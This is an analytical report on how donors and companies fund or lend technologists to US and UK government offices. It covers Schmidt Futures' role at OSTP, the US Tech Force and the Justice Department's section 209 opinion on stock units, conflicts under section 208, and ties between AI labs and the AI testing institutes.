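| Payroll | The home employer's | The agency's |
| Salary cost | The agency can repay all, some or none of it, and tops up pay that falls below the federal rate for the job | The agency pays the federal rate and cannot repay the home employer for salary |
| Legal status | Still the home employer's employee, but a federal employee under a list of ethics laws | A federal employee for nearly all purposes |
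| Entry in OPM's central database | Not required | Required |

A donor who wants to cover an assignee's salary through a nonprofit therefore needs a detail.

### Why the outside salary can be lawful

Section 209 applies to assignees on detail, as do section 208 on financial conflicts, the limits on lobbying after leaving government, and the financial disclosure rules. But the same subsection of the Act that lists these laws also lets an agency accept a person on detail without reimbursing the home employer at all.

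The sensible way to reconcile the two is that Congress authorised the home employer to pay the ordinary salary, but section 209 still forbids other payments for the government work, such as a bonus from the nonprofit for taking the posting or a cheque from a third party.

The position of donors is less clear. Under U.S. Code section 209, an organisation commits a crime if it "makes any contribution to" an official's salary in circumstances that the section forbids. A foundation that gives money so that a named person can take a named government job looks much more like a contributor to that person's salary than one that gives general support to a nonprofit, which then pays its own employee. The Act's pay rules deal with the agency and the home employer but don't address the home employer's donors. How closely a gift is tied to a particular job could therefore matter legally as well as ethically.

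Section 208 does not cover donors' finances, but an agency's ethics lawyers can still object to the appearance of a conflict, as they did in the best-known case.

### Schmidt Futures and the White House science office

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology, including AI. In March 2022, Politico reported that Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salaries of two people there. According to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the investigation, *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*, emails from current and former staff showed that more than a dozen OSTP employees had been associates of Schmidt.

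Schmidt had invested heavily in the technologies the office dealt with. Grassley (2023), a letter from Republican senator Chuck Grassley, lists Google, the AI companies Abacus.AI and Sandbox AQ, and the military AI company Rebellion Defense among Schmidt's reported investments.

Grassley's letter, citing Politico, quotes an August 2021 email from Elaine Ho, then OSTP's deputy chief of staff for workforce. Ho wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source for Marc", meaning Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Aidinoff would join OSTP as a "Day One" fellow of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy nonprofit, which Ho had already contacted. Six weeks into the fellowship, Aidinoff became OSTP's acting chief of staff and the fellowship ended.

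The email shows that officials matched a named funder to a named recruit and routed the money through the federation. It doesn't show that Schmidt Futures suggested Aidinoff or asked for anything in return. The initiative seems to have come from the Department of Energy, and Grassley could not see why that department was involved. The outside money covered only six weeks, but they came immediately before one of the most senior jobs in the office.

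OSTP's own lawyers were worried about staff funded by Schmidt. The former general counsel said that efforts to have Schmidt's foundation pay for some staff raised significant ethical concerns, according to Becker's Hospital Review. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) adds that the legal team urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures. The general counsel, Rachel Wallace, later filed a whistleblower complaint, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. The lawyers' objections deserve more weight than those of a watchdog reading staff lists, because the lawyers were responsible for applying the rules and knew the office from the inside, though their concerns don't establish that anyone broke the law.

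Tom Kalil, the chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures and a former OSTP official, also worked for OSTP as an unpaid consultant while still employed by Schmidt Futures, Politico reported. Because the government did not pay him, his outside salary was not a problem under section 209. But section 208 could have restricted him more than a federation fellow. If OSTP had formally appointed him, Schmidt Futures' financial interests would have counted as his own, whereas for a fellow employed by the federation with Schmidt's money, only the federation's interests would have counted this way. Putting a nonprofit between the donor and the official can therefore remove a legal restriction even though the money comes from the same donor.

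Two more OSTP officials worked part-time at the Broad Institute, a biotechnology research centre, according to Winters. Schmidt chaired its board, and Eric Lander had run it before becoming OSTP's director.

### The Day One Project

The Washington Times (2022) noted that Schmidt Futures could not fund IPA assignees directly because it was legally a limited liability company. The Tech Transparency Project found that Kalil had discussed this restriction on companies in a 2019 podcast interview and had called the IPA programme "very underappreciated".

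The federation, as a nonprofit, could use the Act. Its Day One Project developed policy ideas for the incoming Biden administration. In 2021 it launched a Talent Hub to place "Impact Fellows" in agencies through the IPA and other hiring routes.

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that investigates technology companies, published its report in December 2022, two days before Politico's second article on the subject. The report counted at least 24 fellows in offices including the Departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy and Transportation, the White House budget office and the Federal Trade Commission. Most of the posts had little to do with AI, but one fellow went to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services to work on immigration policy and AI.

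#### What the critics concluded

The Tech Transparency Project concluded that Schmidt was installing allies where they could advance his financial interests. It documented the placements and the funding link well, but not the motive. Its main evidence is that fellows worked in areas where Schmidt had investments. For example, at least six worked on clean energy at the Department of Energy, and Schmidt had invested in clean energy start-ups. But his estimated $21 billion is spread over so many companies that he will have a stake in something relevant to almost any technology post. This makes the overlap poor evidence of a scheme, but it also means that almost any technology post he helps fund will present a possible conflict of interest.

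The evidence in the AI example is weak. The watchdog suggested that Rebellion Defense had contracts with the immigration agency, citing an engineer at the company who recalled meeting some of its founders while working with the agency. The engineer could easily have met them in an earlier job.

The federation also removed a fellow from its online roster around the day of Politico's first article. The watchdog took this as a sign of concealment, which is possible, but the federation may just have been updating the page, since another fellow, with no known connection to Schmidt, disappeared from it a few months later. More importantly, Schmidt Futures listed the removed fellow, who worked at the General Services Administration, on its own staff at the same time, which is a direct tie to the donor.

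Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained more broadly that federal AI policy put AI development ahead of protecting people from it, and that this reflected the wishes of Schmidt and others who stood to gain. He may be right about the direction of policy, but he relied mostly on Schmidt's years chairing a national commission on AI, and much less on anything a fellow did.

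#### The replies

Schmidt Futures published its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) on the day of Politico's first article. It described itself as one of 20 contributors to a fund that a neutral party administered according to agencies' needs, and said it had no control over "specific appointments, policies or agencies". It said OSTP kept full discretion over its own appointments and decisions. It added that the government had used pooled philanthropic money to staff agencies for over 25 years, and that the 1976 law creating OSTP encourages its director to use the services and personnel of private organisations.

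The federation described the Talent Hub as putting fellows into "places of critical need across government". Another point in the donors' defence, reported in Politico's December article, was that Schmidt Futures supplied under 30% of the Day One Project's money.

Schmidt Futures and Winters agreed that the government doesn't spend enough on this kind of expertise. Schmidt Futures called OSTP "chronically underfunded" and offered private money, while Winters wanted Congress to pay so that agencies would not have to rely on outside groups with conflicts of interest.

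#### Whether pooling the money was enough

If Schmidt Futures, one of 20 donors, gave just below 30% of the funding, its share would be nearly six times the 5% average. Spread evenly over 24 fellows, that share would pay for about seven of them. The Tech Transparency Project also found an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* stating that Schmidt Futures had "led" the effort to establish the Day One Project, and the federation's 2021 annual report listed Schmidt Futures first among its funders.

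The size of the share matters less than whether the pool keeps donors and officials apart. It does so if donors cannot steer money to particular people and the people in the jobs don't connect their pay with a particular donor. Ho's email casts doubt on the first condition, because officials had apparently arranged Schmidt's money for Aidinoff before he arrived. Other evidence casts doubt on the second. An education and technology summit listed a federation fellow at the Department of Education, who was also an adviser to Schmidt Futures, as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow". Politico, in a passage that Grassley quotes, reported that White House officials sometimes viewed the federation and Schmidt Futures "interchangeably".

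So the pool did not work as its defenders said, at least in Aidinoff's case. Schmidt Futures could fairly answer that an official's shorthand, or a job title at a conference, gave it no control over anyone. Neither the Tech Transparency Project nor Grassley identified an instruction from Schmidt Futures to a fellow, or a decision that a fellow changed. A smaller objection still stands, because the fellows and their managers could often tell which donor was paying, and a manager who hoped for another free staff member had a reason to keep that donor happy.

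Pooling also made the money harder to trace. When Schmidt chaired the commission on AI, he filed a 38-page disclosure of his financial conflicts, though Winters reports that the government withheld all of it from the public. He faced no similar requirement when he funded other people's government salaries. Schmidt Futures was a company, so it did not have to list its grants in a public tax filing as a foundation would.

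### Senator Grassley's inquiry

Grassley wrote to Arati Prabhakar, OSTP's new director, on 10 January 2023. OPM's guidance requires an IPA assignment to serve "a sound public purpose", and Grassley argued that this "does not include serving the interests of corporations or their shareholders". The letter made six requests, with a deadline of 24 January:

1. a list of everyone who had worked at OSTP under the IPA since Biden took office, with their duties;
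2. a list of those whose salaries the federation had paid in whole or in part;
3. records of the agreements behind each assignment, including goals, benefits, salary, supervision and conflict-of-interest laws;
4. all records that mentioned the federation, the Day One Project, Schmidt or his companies;
5. all communications between OSTP and those organisations;
6. a description of how OSTP chose IPA candidates and checked them for conflicts.

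No reply from OSTP seems to be public.

Grassley might have learned less from the agreements than expected. OPM's list of what the agreements should contain includes the home employer and the split of costs, but not the employer's donors. An agreement for a federation fellow could therefore be complete and accurate without mentioning Schmidt. The communications were more likely to show whether anyone had arranged a particular gift for a particular person.

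The letter also went only to OSTP, although most of the 24 fellows worked elsewhere. Grassley would have had to write to each agency separately to trace them all, because no central office had the records.

### What GAO found about the records

GAO had reported this problem in January 2022, two months before Politico's first article. It examined the Departments of Defense and Energy, the General Services Administration and NASA, which together took in 519 IPA assignees between fiscal years 2016 and 2020. That total is incomplete because the Defense Department could not determine whether some of its components had any assignees.

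GAO then compared the agencies' numbers with OPM's database. Energy had counted 53 incoming assignees from fiscal year 2016 to June 2019, but the database showed one. OPM required agencies to report appointments but not details, the kind of assignment that allows an outside salary, and all four agencies used only details.

The government used to collect more data on these agreements. In a 1989 review, GAO counted 3,996 agreements at 36 agencies over five fiscal years, or about 800 a year. In May 1997, OPM stopped requiring agencies to send in their agreements. OPM's online list of participating organisations contains information that agencies supplied for fiscal year 2010.

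GAO recommended that OPM start collecting complete data on details. OPM refused, arguing that the agencies already kept accurate records and that a new reporting requirement would burden them and might discourage them from using the programme. GAO replied that OPM could ask for the numbers at regular intervals, as GAO had just done, and that apart from parts of the Defense Department, the agencies had responded promptly and in full.

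GAO's argument is stronger, since the regulations already allow OPM to demand reports and a yearly list would cost very little. But GAO mainly wanted the data so that OPM could help agencies fill skills gaps. Grassley could have used a headcount to see where to look for IPA assignees, but it would not have shown who funded their home employers.

#### The case for the programme

The same audit contains good evidence that agencies need these people. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that the programme brought in top specialists they otherwise had trouble getting. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, used an assignee to manage AI programmes, and its officials credited the work with major innovations in voice recognition. They also said that university researchers liked working on a big federal project without giving up tenure. Assignees made up less than 1% of each agency's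 civilian workforce.

Officials at the four agencies told GAO that they checked assignees' finances for conflicts of interest the same way they checked those of permanent staff. GAO also found that every assignee in the documents it reviewed had a supervisor. These safeguards address a fellow's own conflicts, but a fellow's financial disclosure form is not designed to show what a donor to the fellow's employer owns.

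Agencies did not need donors for these arrangements. GAO reviewed a varied but unrepresentative sample of 53 agreements and found that agencies most often reimbursed all or most of the assignee's salary, including 25 cases in which they reimbursed all of it. The Department of Energy asked home employers to cover at least 15% of the cost. They did so in seven of the nine incoming assignments GAO checked, saving the department an average of $33,000 each. NASA set a similar goal in 2008 but dropped it two years later because most of its partner universities could not afford to share the cost.

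Philanthropic money is therefore most useful to offices with small budgets, such as OSTP, and to nonprofits without research grants of their own. The four agencies usually found assignees through existing contacts and did not advertise the posts, which favours nonprofits whose staff and funders already know the officials.

### Horizon's agency fellows and later developments

The IPA clearly covers the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, where Politico found Horizon fellows in 2023. A fellow who joins one of them on detail may have to file a financial disclosure.

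The 90-day rule could be a problem for Horizon fellows, because Horizon starts paying them only when their placements begin. A fellow joining an agency under the IPA would need an earlier start date with Horizon, or the agency would need a different legal route.

Horizon looks at least as dependent on one donor as the Day One Project. Good Ventures accounted for 39% of Horizon's recorded grants, while Schmidt Futures reportedly provided under 30% of the Day One Project's funding. But nothing like Ho's email has surfaced for Horizon, and its fellows apply to a general programme before they look for a host office.

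The IPA route remains open to any nonprofit that can get an agency to certify it. The Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* describes another such service, in which agencies can fully fund, partly fund or not fund the person they take. OPM accepted GAO's other recommendation and has clarified in its guidance that assignees can lead projects and assign work but cannot rate, reward or discipline federal employees. OPM still does not require agencies to submit their agreements.

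The federation has since moved further into AI. In October 2026 it announced a new class of AI safety fellows, chosen from 3,700 applicants (Federation of American Scientists, *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier*, 2026). Their subjects include how the government should evaluate frontier models before using them, how to protect against biological threats, and what workforce is needed to keep AI systems safe.

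These fellows develop policy proposals, which does not in itself put them in government jobs. But the federation still runs its Talent Hub, and if an agency wanted a fellow on detail, the federation could keep paying the fellow's salary once it met the 90-day rule. The agency would not have to tell OPM.

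## Company employees and company-funded fellows in government departments

Ordinary companies cannot lend staff to federal agencies under the IPA. Company employees who join the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched on 15 December 2025, instead take unpaid leave and draw a government salary. They remain employed by their technology companies, and many will receive more company shares while they work in government.

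### The US Tech Force

Most Tech Force recruits are early-career software engineers, data scientists and similar specialists. OPM, the government's personnel agency, wanted about 1,000 of them in the first cohort, on two-year terms and salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). The programme also recruits engineering managers from partner companies to lead and mentor them, and these managers do not have to sell their shares. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, an OPM spokesperson said the agency was seeking more than 100 managers.

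OPM finds and tests the candidates, but each agency hires, pays and supervises its own. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, the teams report directly to the agency head or to someone the head chooses. Their managers may therefore have more access to senior officials than their grade would suggest.

At the launch, OPM named 29 partner companies. They included developers of general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google, through its public sector arm), the chipmaker Nvidia, and the defence contractors Palantir and Anduril. In June 2026, OPM added nine more, including Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Anthropic was on neither list.

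Partner companies provide training, nominate employees for government service and promise to consider former Tech Force members for jobs. The promise about jobs gives even recruits with no outside employer some reason to care what those companies think.

The companies describe taking part as public service. In NOTUS's *Silicon Valley Has Bought Into Trump's 'Tech Force'*, the head of government affairs at Snowflake, a data company, called it a "patriotic imperative" and said Snowflake would let employees volunteer rather than pick them. Palantir also said participation was voluntary. Will Rinehart, who studies AI policy at the American Enterprise Institute, said companies were joining because the administration is "very transactional" and joining requires little of them.

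Some partners also hope government will use more of what they sell. When Moveworks, which makes AI assistants, joined Tech Force in June, its founder praised AI agents that resolve most IT support requests without human help, a capability his company sells. "That same capability belongs inside government," he told FedScoop (*Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*).

The administration partly caused the shortage that Tech Force addresses. The government has lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since President Trump returned to office, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). It also closed 18F, an in-house technology consultancy. Donald Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Nextgov/FCW that bringing in technologists was valuable, but that the government needed them partly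 because it had driven out talented people. Agencies still have to fill the gap, and the chief information officer of the housing department told FedScoop that he would hire 50 to 100 Tech Force candidates if he could.

### How many company employees have started

OPM has publicly confirmed one company manager's placement through Tech Force. In May 2026, its director, Scott Kupor, told Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) that three or four company managers were in the process of joining. Later that month, Kevin Hennecken, who leads Tech Force, told FedScoop that the first would start at OPM the following week and that at least 15 more were waiting for a suitable agency. The first manager had started by June, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*.

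The programme has since grown. On 17 November, Kupor said that "just about 500 engineers" were working for agencies, half the original goal (Alder 2026, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*). That is about 3% of the IT staff the government had lost by May. The figure does not separate company managers from other recruits. More managers have probably arrived since June, but there is no public count to compare with the target of more than 100.

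OPM also declined to name the first manager's home employer, so people outside government cannot tell which contracts and products the manager should avoid.

### The Justice Department's opinion on company shares

An employee on leave may keep receiving restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promised shares that employees usually forfeit if they resign. Tech Force therefore raised the question of whether shares received during a government term count as outside pay for government work, which section 209 bans.

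At the December launch, Kupor told reporters that OPM felt it had "run down all the various conflict issues". But OPM did not send the Justice Department its memo about the shares until 19 January 2026. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) later called the question "an existential challenge". His reason was that nearly everyone the programme wanted from industry would have substantial deferred pay, and making them give it up would be "unworkable".

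The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, gave OPM oral advice on 4 February and set out its reasons on 3 March in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026). The office concluded that RSUs awarded before government service could generally keep vesting without violating section 209.

#### The facts the lawyers assumed

OPM asked the lawyers to consider a hypothetical employee of Company A, a large, publicly traded technology company with many kinds of business and customers. Company A has contracts with several federal agencies, including the one where the employee will work. In December 2024, before anyone had discussed Tech Force with the employee, Company A awarded the employee RSUs that vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years, on the sole condition that the employee remains employed by Company A.

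In January 2026, the employee starts a 12-month government job on unpaid leave. Company A has nominated the employee for Tech Force but not steered them towards a particular agency. OPM also told the lawyers to assume that the employee would stand aside from any matter affecting Company A.

If the award were worth a hypothetical $600,000, it would vest in twelve instalments of $50,000. The employee would receive four of these, or $200,000, during the government term, which is at least as much as a Tech Force salary. Another $200,000 would already have vested in 2025, and the last $200,000 would vest in 2027, after the employee had returned to Company A. These figures assume a steady share price. If the price doubled just before the term began, the employee would receive $400,000 in shares during that year.

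#### The six factors

Section 209 forbids outside pay only if it is compensation for government service. The Justice Department has long read this to require "an intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government work, and it uses six factors to decide whether that link exists.

| Factor | Finding on the assumed facts | What could change the finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Dealings between the agency and the company | The company is a contractor, but the contract is probably not a large part of either side's business | A small agency with a large contract, or a company that depends on federal work |
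| 2. The employee's ability to influence government for the company | Small, because the employee works on specific technical projects, holds no policy post and avoids the company's matters | A policy role, or recusal that does not work |
| 3. The company's stated intent | Partner companies will confirm that they do not mean to pay for government service | Signs that the assurance is unreliable |
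| 4. Other evidence of motive | RSUs reward past work and encourage employees to stay | A discretionary award close to the nomination |
| 5. The same benefit for people outside government | RSUs also vest during medical, parental and personal leave | Better benefits for people who join the government than for those on comparable leave |
| 6. A basis unrelated to government service | The December 2024 award fixed the amounts and dates | Different terms for employees who join the government |

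The lawyers gave little weight to the third factor, since a company is unlikely to announce that it is paying a public official. The fifth depends on how each company handles leave. A company that lets employees keep their benefits while on leave to teach or help a start-up has a good argument that it is not rewarding government service in particular. The argument is weaker if the company has only ever granted leave for illness, parenthood and government jobs, though the lawyers did not think this would be decisive.

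Company A might also have a "civic leave" policy that provides up to 13 months of health insurance. The lawyers thought this could be a problem if employees who took leave for other kinds of work did not get the same insurance, even if the RSUs were lawful.

#### Are the shares pay for past work?

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel kept RSUs separate from government service by treating them as something the employee had already earned by December 2024. It drew on advice from 1976 about White House Fellows, who take a year away from their usual jobs to work in government. Under that advice, a company could count the fellowship year towards a fellow's seniority, which might bring longer holidays in later years. But it could not ordinarily give the fellow several weeks of paid holiday as if earned during that year.

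The lawyers concluded that RSUs were permitted, but admitted that they were a "closer question" than seniority. RSUs are partly payment for staying at the company, since an employee who resigns the day before an instalment vests loses that instalment. The company lets them vest during a year in government, which treats that year as a year of staying at the company. In the invented example, the employee receives $200,000 as a result.

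Still, the lawyers had a good answer under the wording of section 209. The employee would get the same $200,000 by continuing to work at Company A or taking parental leave, so it is hard to call the money payment for government work. They also relied on a 2022 opinion about Stanford University, which let a professor on government leave keep a cheap mortgage. Stanford had discretion over the leave, but once it approved the leave, the mortgage benefit followed automatically. At Company A, RSU vesting likewise continues automatically once the company approves the leave.

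The argument shows that the money is probably not a reward for government service, but the employee may still care how well the company does, which is what section 208 addresses.

#### Nominations and new awards

The reasoning is weaker if a company can choose to give someone extra shares. A manager could receive an unusually large award in March, accept a nomination in April and start work at an agency in June. Every share would predate the government job, but the company might have made the award to offset some of the pay cut.

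The lawyers therefore advised OPM to instruct partner companies to grant any discretionary RSUs before making nominations or any related decisions. They declined to say how they would treat a discretionary award made shortly after a nomination. They were also wary of an award made just before a nomination, since the company would probably have already known whom it meant to nominate.

This is a useful safeguard against a disguised bonus, but it covers only awards made as an employee enters government. A company could still give a generous award when the employee returns. Section 209 might apply if the company promised the award beforehand or clearly gave it for the government work, but an unspoken expectation would be very hard to prove.

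#### What the opinion leaves open

The lawyers did not consider pay packages for top executives or the RSUs of start-ups, which often use shares to save cash rather than to keep staff. They also did not consider an exception in section 209 for certain stock plans run by a former employer. OPM had told them that the typical recruit would be "young, relatively inexperienced" and on a standard pay package. But OPM's spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the main users of the opinion would probably be the managers, whose awards are likely to be larger and more at the company's discretion.

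Several partners also differ from Company A. OpenAI and Anduril were privately held when the lawyers wrote, and NOTUS describes Palantir as primarily a government contractor. A company that earns much of its revenue from federal agencies has a closer relationship with them than the lawyers assumed under the first factor. The lawyers suggested that a company with unusually strong ties to one agency might refuse to give employees leave to work there, but they did not think the law required it to refuse.

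Kupor pointed out that the opinion binds the executive branch, which gives companies and agencies some assurance. It also applies to people in similar positions outside Tech Force, and Kupor said OPM would use it to build more exchange programmes. But it does not clear any particular employee, because the lawyers said each case would depend on its own facts.

### Section 208 and a company that still employs the official

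The opinion relies on recusal to address the harder legal problem. A manager on leave has at least three financial interests that count under section 208: any company shares they own, their unvested RSUs, and the company's own finances. The company's finances count because the employee in OPM's hypothetical "is formally still employed" there.

Federal ethics regulations exempt some small shareholdings. An official may generally work on a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract, if the official's holdings in the affected companies total no more than $15,000. For a general matter, such as a rule for the industry, the limit is $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 across all the affected companies. These exemptions cover publicly traded securities, not shares in a private company. A single instalment in the invented example is worth $50,000, which exceeds the limit for either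 kind of matter unless the employee sells most of it. The exemptions also probably do not cover unvested RSUs, because these are promises of shares rather than shares.

The exemptions would give little help even to an employee who owned no shares, because they deal with what an official owns and do not exempt the interests of the company that employs the official. The same regulations allow someone on leave from a university, such as a professor, to work on general matters that affect the university, as long as they do not affect it differently from other universities, but there is no matching exemption for company employees.

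Selling their shares would remove one incentive for Tech Force managers to favour their companies, but they would still have to stay out of the companies' affairs, because section 208 applies so widely to people who remain company employees. The public argument over whether they should sell therefore misses part of the problem. Resigning would do more, because the company's interests would stop counting as the manager's own, at least until talks about a return began, but the manager would usually lose the unvested RSUs.

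A waiver would be hard to defend for a contract that mattered to the company, because the employee in the example starts work in government with $400,000 still to vest and a job to return to.

An official who resigned from a company to join government can later return to it. Greg Barbaccia, who promoted Tech Force while he was federal chief information officer, left government to go back to Palantir, according to Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*. Section 208 does not cover an official's mere hope of returning to a former employer.

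### Government AI work that would remain

How much a manager could do depends on their home employer. Someone on leave from OpenAI who joins an agency that processes benefit claims could probably help move old records to a new database or repair a website, provided OpenAI had no stake in the work. They could also contribute to a broad plan for training staff, as long as it did not favour particular products.

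They could not take part in choosing between OpenAI and Google for a new assistant, or write the technical requirements for a contract OpenAI planned to bid on. If the agency already used OpenAI's models, even improving the system could be a problem, because greater use might bring the company more money. They probably could not work on a safety rule aimed at the few companies that build frontier models either.

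A manager from Uber or Zoom would have fewer difficulties with the same AI projects. One from Microsoft, Google or Amazon might have more, since those companies sell cloud computing and other services as well as AI. If Company A has a diversified business, as assumed, it looks less dependent on a government contract, but its employee also has more to avoid.

Tech Force's stated purpose makes this awkward, because OPM wants it to speed up the government's use of AI. The Institute for Law & AI lists AI implementation first among Tech Force's project types, but the projects also include building applications, modernising data and delivering digital services. At an OPM roundtable, officials from the defence, treasury and health departments discussed using technical staff to improve digital services and replace old systems. A manager with good organisational skills could do plenty of useful work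 on such projects without dealing with their company's products.

Section 208 also covers actively supervising a subordinate's work, so a manager cannot resolve the conflict of interest by handing the choice of an AI model to a junior engineer and continuing to direct that engineer. Someone else has to take over that part of the project, and an agency that recruited the manager because nobody else understood AI might not have anyone suitable.

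The lawyers relied on recusal twice, first to assume no conflict under section 208 and then to find, under section 209, that the employee would have little ability to influence the government. If recusal proved impractical, the conclusion about the RSUs would also lose some support.

The institute noted that Tech Force's project list did not include testing frontier models and suggested adding it. Company managers would be among the people best able to do this work, but they could not test their own company's model. A rival's results might also affect their company if the government used the tests to decide which models to buy.

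### Objections and OPM's replies

Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, thought section 208 was "where the danger is". He doubted that people who advise on AI while owning AI shares could easily recuse themselves, and said an ethics lawyer would have to keep checking what each person was doing. He told Nextgov/FCW that the Bush administration would have considered the arrangement "a no-go".

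Presidential nominees have often had to sell such holdings. According to an appendix published by the National Academies, interpretations of section 208 forced nominees to give up interests in companies that might have business before their agencies, which caused hardship for people whose stock options had not vested. The comparison supports Painter's caution, but a manager on a few technical projects has much narrower duties than a nominee who runs an agency, so an agency can more easily keep the manager away from a conflict.

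Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, objected to people remaining employed by companies while working for the government, as well as to their shares. Brown asked why the government was replacing its own staff with people who "may still be beholden to an outside employer". Brown said that if companies had better people, those people should leave their jobs before working for the government. Michael Fallings, a lawyer who spoke to the same outlet, also questioned whose side an employee with two employers would be on.

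Requiring managers to resign would answer much of this objection. But in the hypothetical example, the employee would lose $400,000 in unvested shares and the right to return by joining the government. A few people might accept those terms, but it would be hard to recruit 100 managers that way.

In *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026), Kupor did not dismiss the risk of conflicts of interest, but argued that government should accept "some modicum of risk" to bring in experienced people. He said OPM would not put someone from the private sector in a position to make a procurement decision.

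That promise is welcome but too narrow. A manager can influence a purchase without signing the contract, for instance by designing a system that works best with one company's model or persuading colleagues that a project needs a certain feature. OPM told the Justice Department to assume recusal from "any matter affecting their origin company," which is much broader. Whether agencies follow the broad or the narrow version will matter more than the answer about RSUs.

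Neither version covers what a manager learns. A manager who avoids every purchasing decision could still find out what an agency plans to buy, what it dislikes about a competitor's product or how much it can spend. Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places Appendix 2* (2021) describes safeguards in other exchange schemes, including financial disclosure, ethics training and a ban on access to commercially valuable non-public information. One scheme also barred companies from billing federal contracts for the salaries of staff they lent. That rule matters less for Tech Force, because the government pays its salaries, but a limit on access to commercially useful information would suit the programme well.

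Some exchanges leave company employees more dependent on their employer than Tech Force does. Defense Department rules in the eCFR, for example, let a private sector employee on exchange keep receiving company pay and benefits. Kupor and Hennecken also want federal employees to spend time in companies. That could teach them how AI companies work and make agencies less reliant on borrowed managers, but the employees might become attached to their host companies.

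So far there is no public evidence that a Tech Force manager has steered a decision towards their home employer. This is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because only one manager is confirmed to have started, and there is no public record of that person's employer or projects. With only one confirmed start, OPM still has time to write down what managers may do before most of them arrive.

### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

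In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on technology. The four were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

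The officers committed to about 120 hours a year and kept their company roles. Federal law generally treats reserve officers on short periods of training duty as special Government employees, a temporary class exempt from section 209, so their companies could keep paying them in full. Section 208 does cover special Government employees, so the officers have to avoid particular matters in which they or their companies have a financial interest. The Army said it would keep them away from work that could benefit their companies.

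The commissions created several potential conflicts of interest. Palantir was already a major supplier of Army software, and Meta had announced a few weeks earlier that it would develop headsets for soldiers with Anduril. Days after the ceremony, the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Contracts of that size take longer than a few days to arrange, so the timing does not show that Weil's commission helped OpenAI.

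Detachment 201 gives the Army access to people it could probably never hire full time. At 120 hours a year, they have less opportunity than a Tech Force manager to shape a project day to day, but they have far more influence in their companies. A Tech Force manager might hope for a promotion from superiors who value government business, while a chief technology officer helps decide what the company will sell to the government. Anything such an officer learns about the Army's needs could be useful at the company, even if they never mention it to anyone. The Justice Department's later opinion offers little guidance here, because its lawyers assumed a mid-level employee on unpaid leave and declined to analyse the pay of top executives.

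### The British fellowship funded by Meta

In July 2025, the British government announced an Open-Source AI Fellowship, which Meta funded with a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The fellows, who would not be Meta employees, would spend a year in government from January 2026, building AI tools that anyone could reuse.

Fellows did not have to work for Meta or own shares in it. They had no Meta manager to please and no right to return to the company, so they had less personal reason to favour it than a Tech Force manager has for favouring a home employer. The American statutes do not apply in Britain, but a rule like section 208 would not ordinarily treat Meta's interests as a fellow's own if Meta paid the fellow only through a grant to the institute.

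The grant was small for Meta, worth roughly £740,000 at the exchange rate of the time. That would pay about eight people for a year at the salary AISI expected to offer for its 2026 research post, before pensions and other costs. But Meta had a clear interest in the subject, because it had released its Llama models for others to download and adapt, while rivals such as OpenAI mainly sold access to models they kept on their own computers. Departments that learned to build on open models would be more likely to use Meta's, and perhaps less likely to support restrictions on releasing such models.

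The British government had good reasons of its own to want open tools. It could run an open model on its own computers, keep sensitive data there and switch suppliers more easily. It named Meta as the funder from the start, so colleagues and outsiders could take the company's interest into account.

As with the AAAS fellows in Congress, a company can stay out of individual appointments and still choose what kind of programme to support. Meta could benefit from a scheme devoted to open-source AI without telling a fellow which model to use. The government could guard against this by letting fellows recommend closed models when those worked better, or by paying for the fellowship itself.

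## Former lab staff at the British and US AI testing institutes

Meta's fellows help British departments build things with AI models, while staff at the British and American testing institutes evaluate the models. Many of the people best qualified to do that learned how at the companies whose products they now test.

### What the institutes do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for dangerous abilities before and after release. It says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, and it supports their safety decisions. CAISI does similar work with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the White House now treats CAISI's work as a key way to decide which models are a real step up in capability.

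The companies give this access by agreement. The American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and a later executive order asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). A company that felt badly treated could offer less access next time, so an institute has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies even if none of its staff have ever worked for one.

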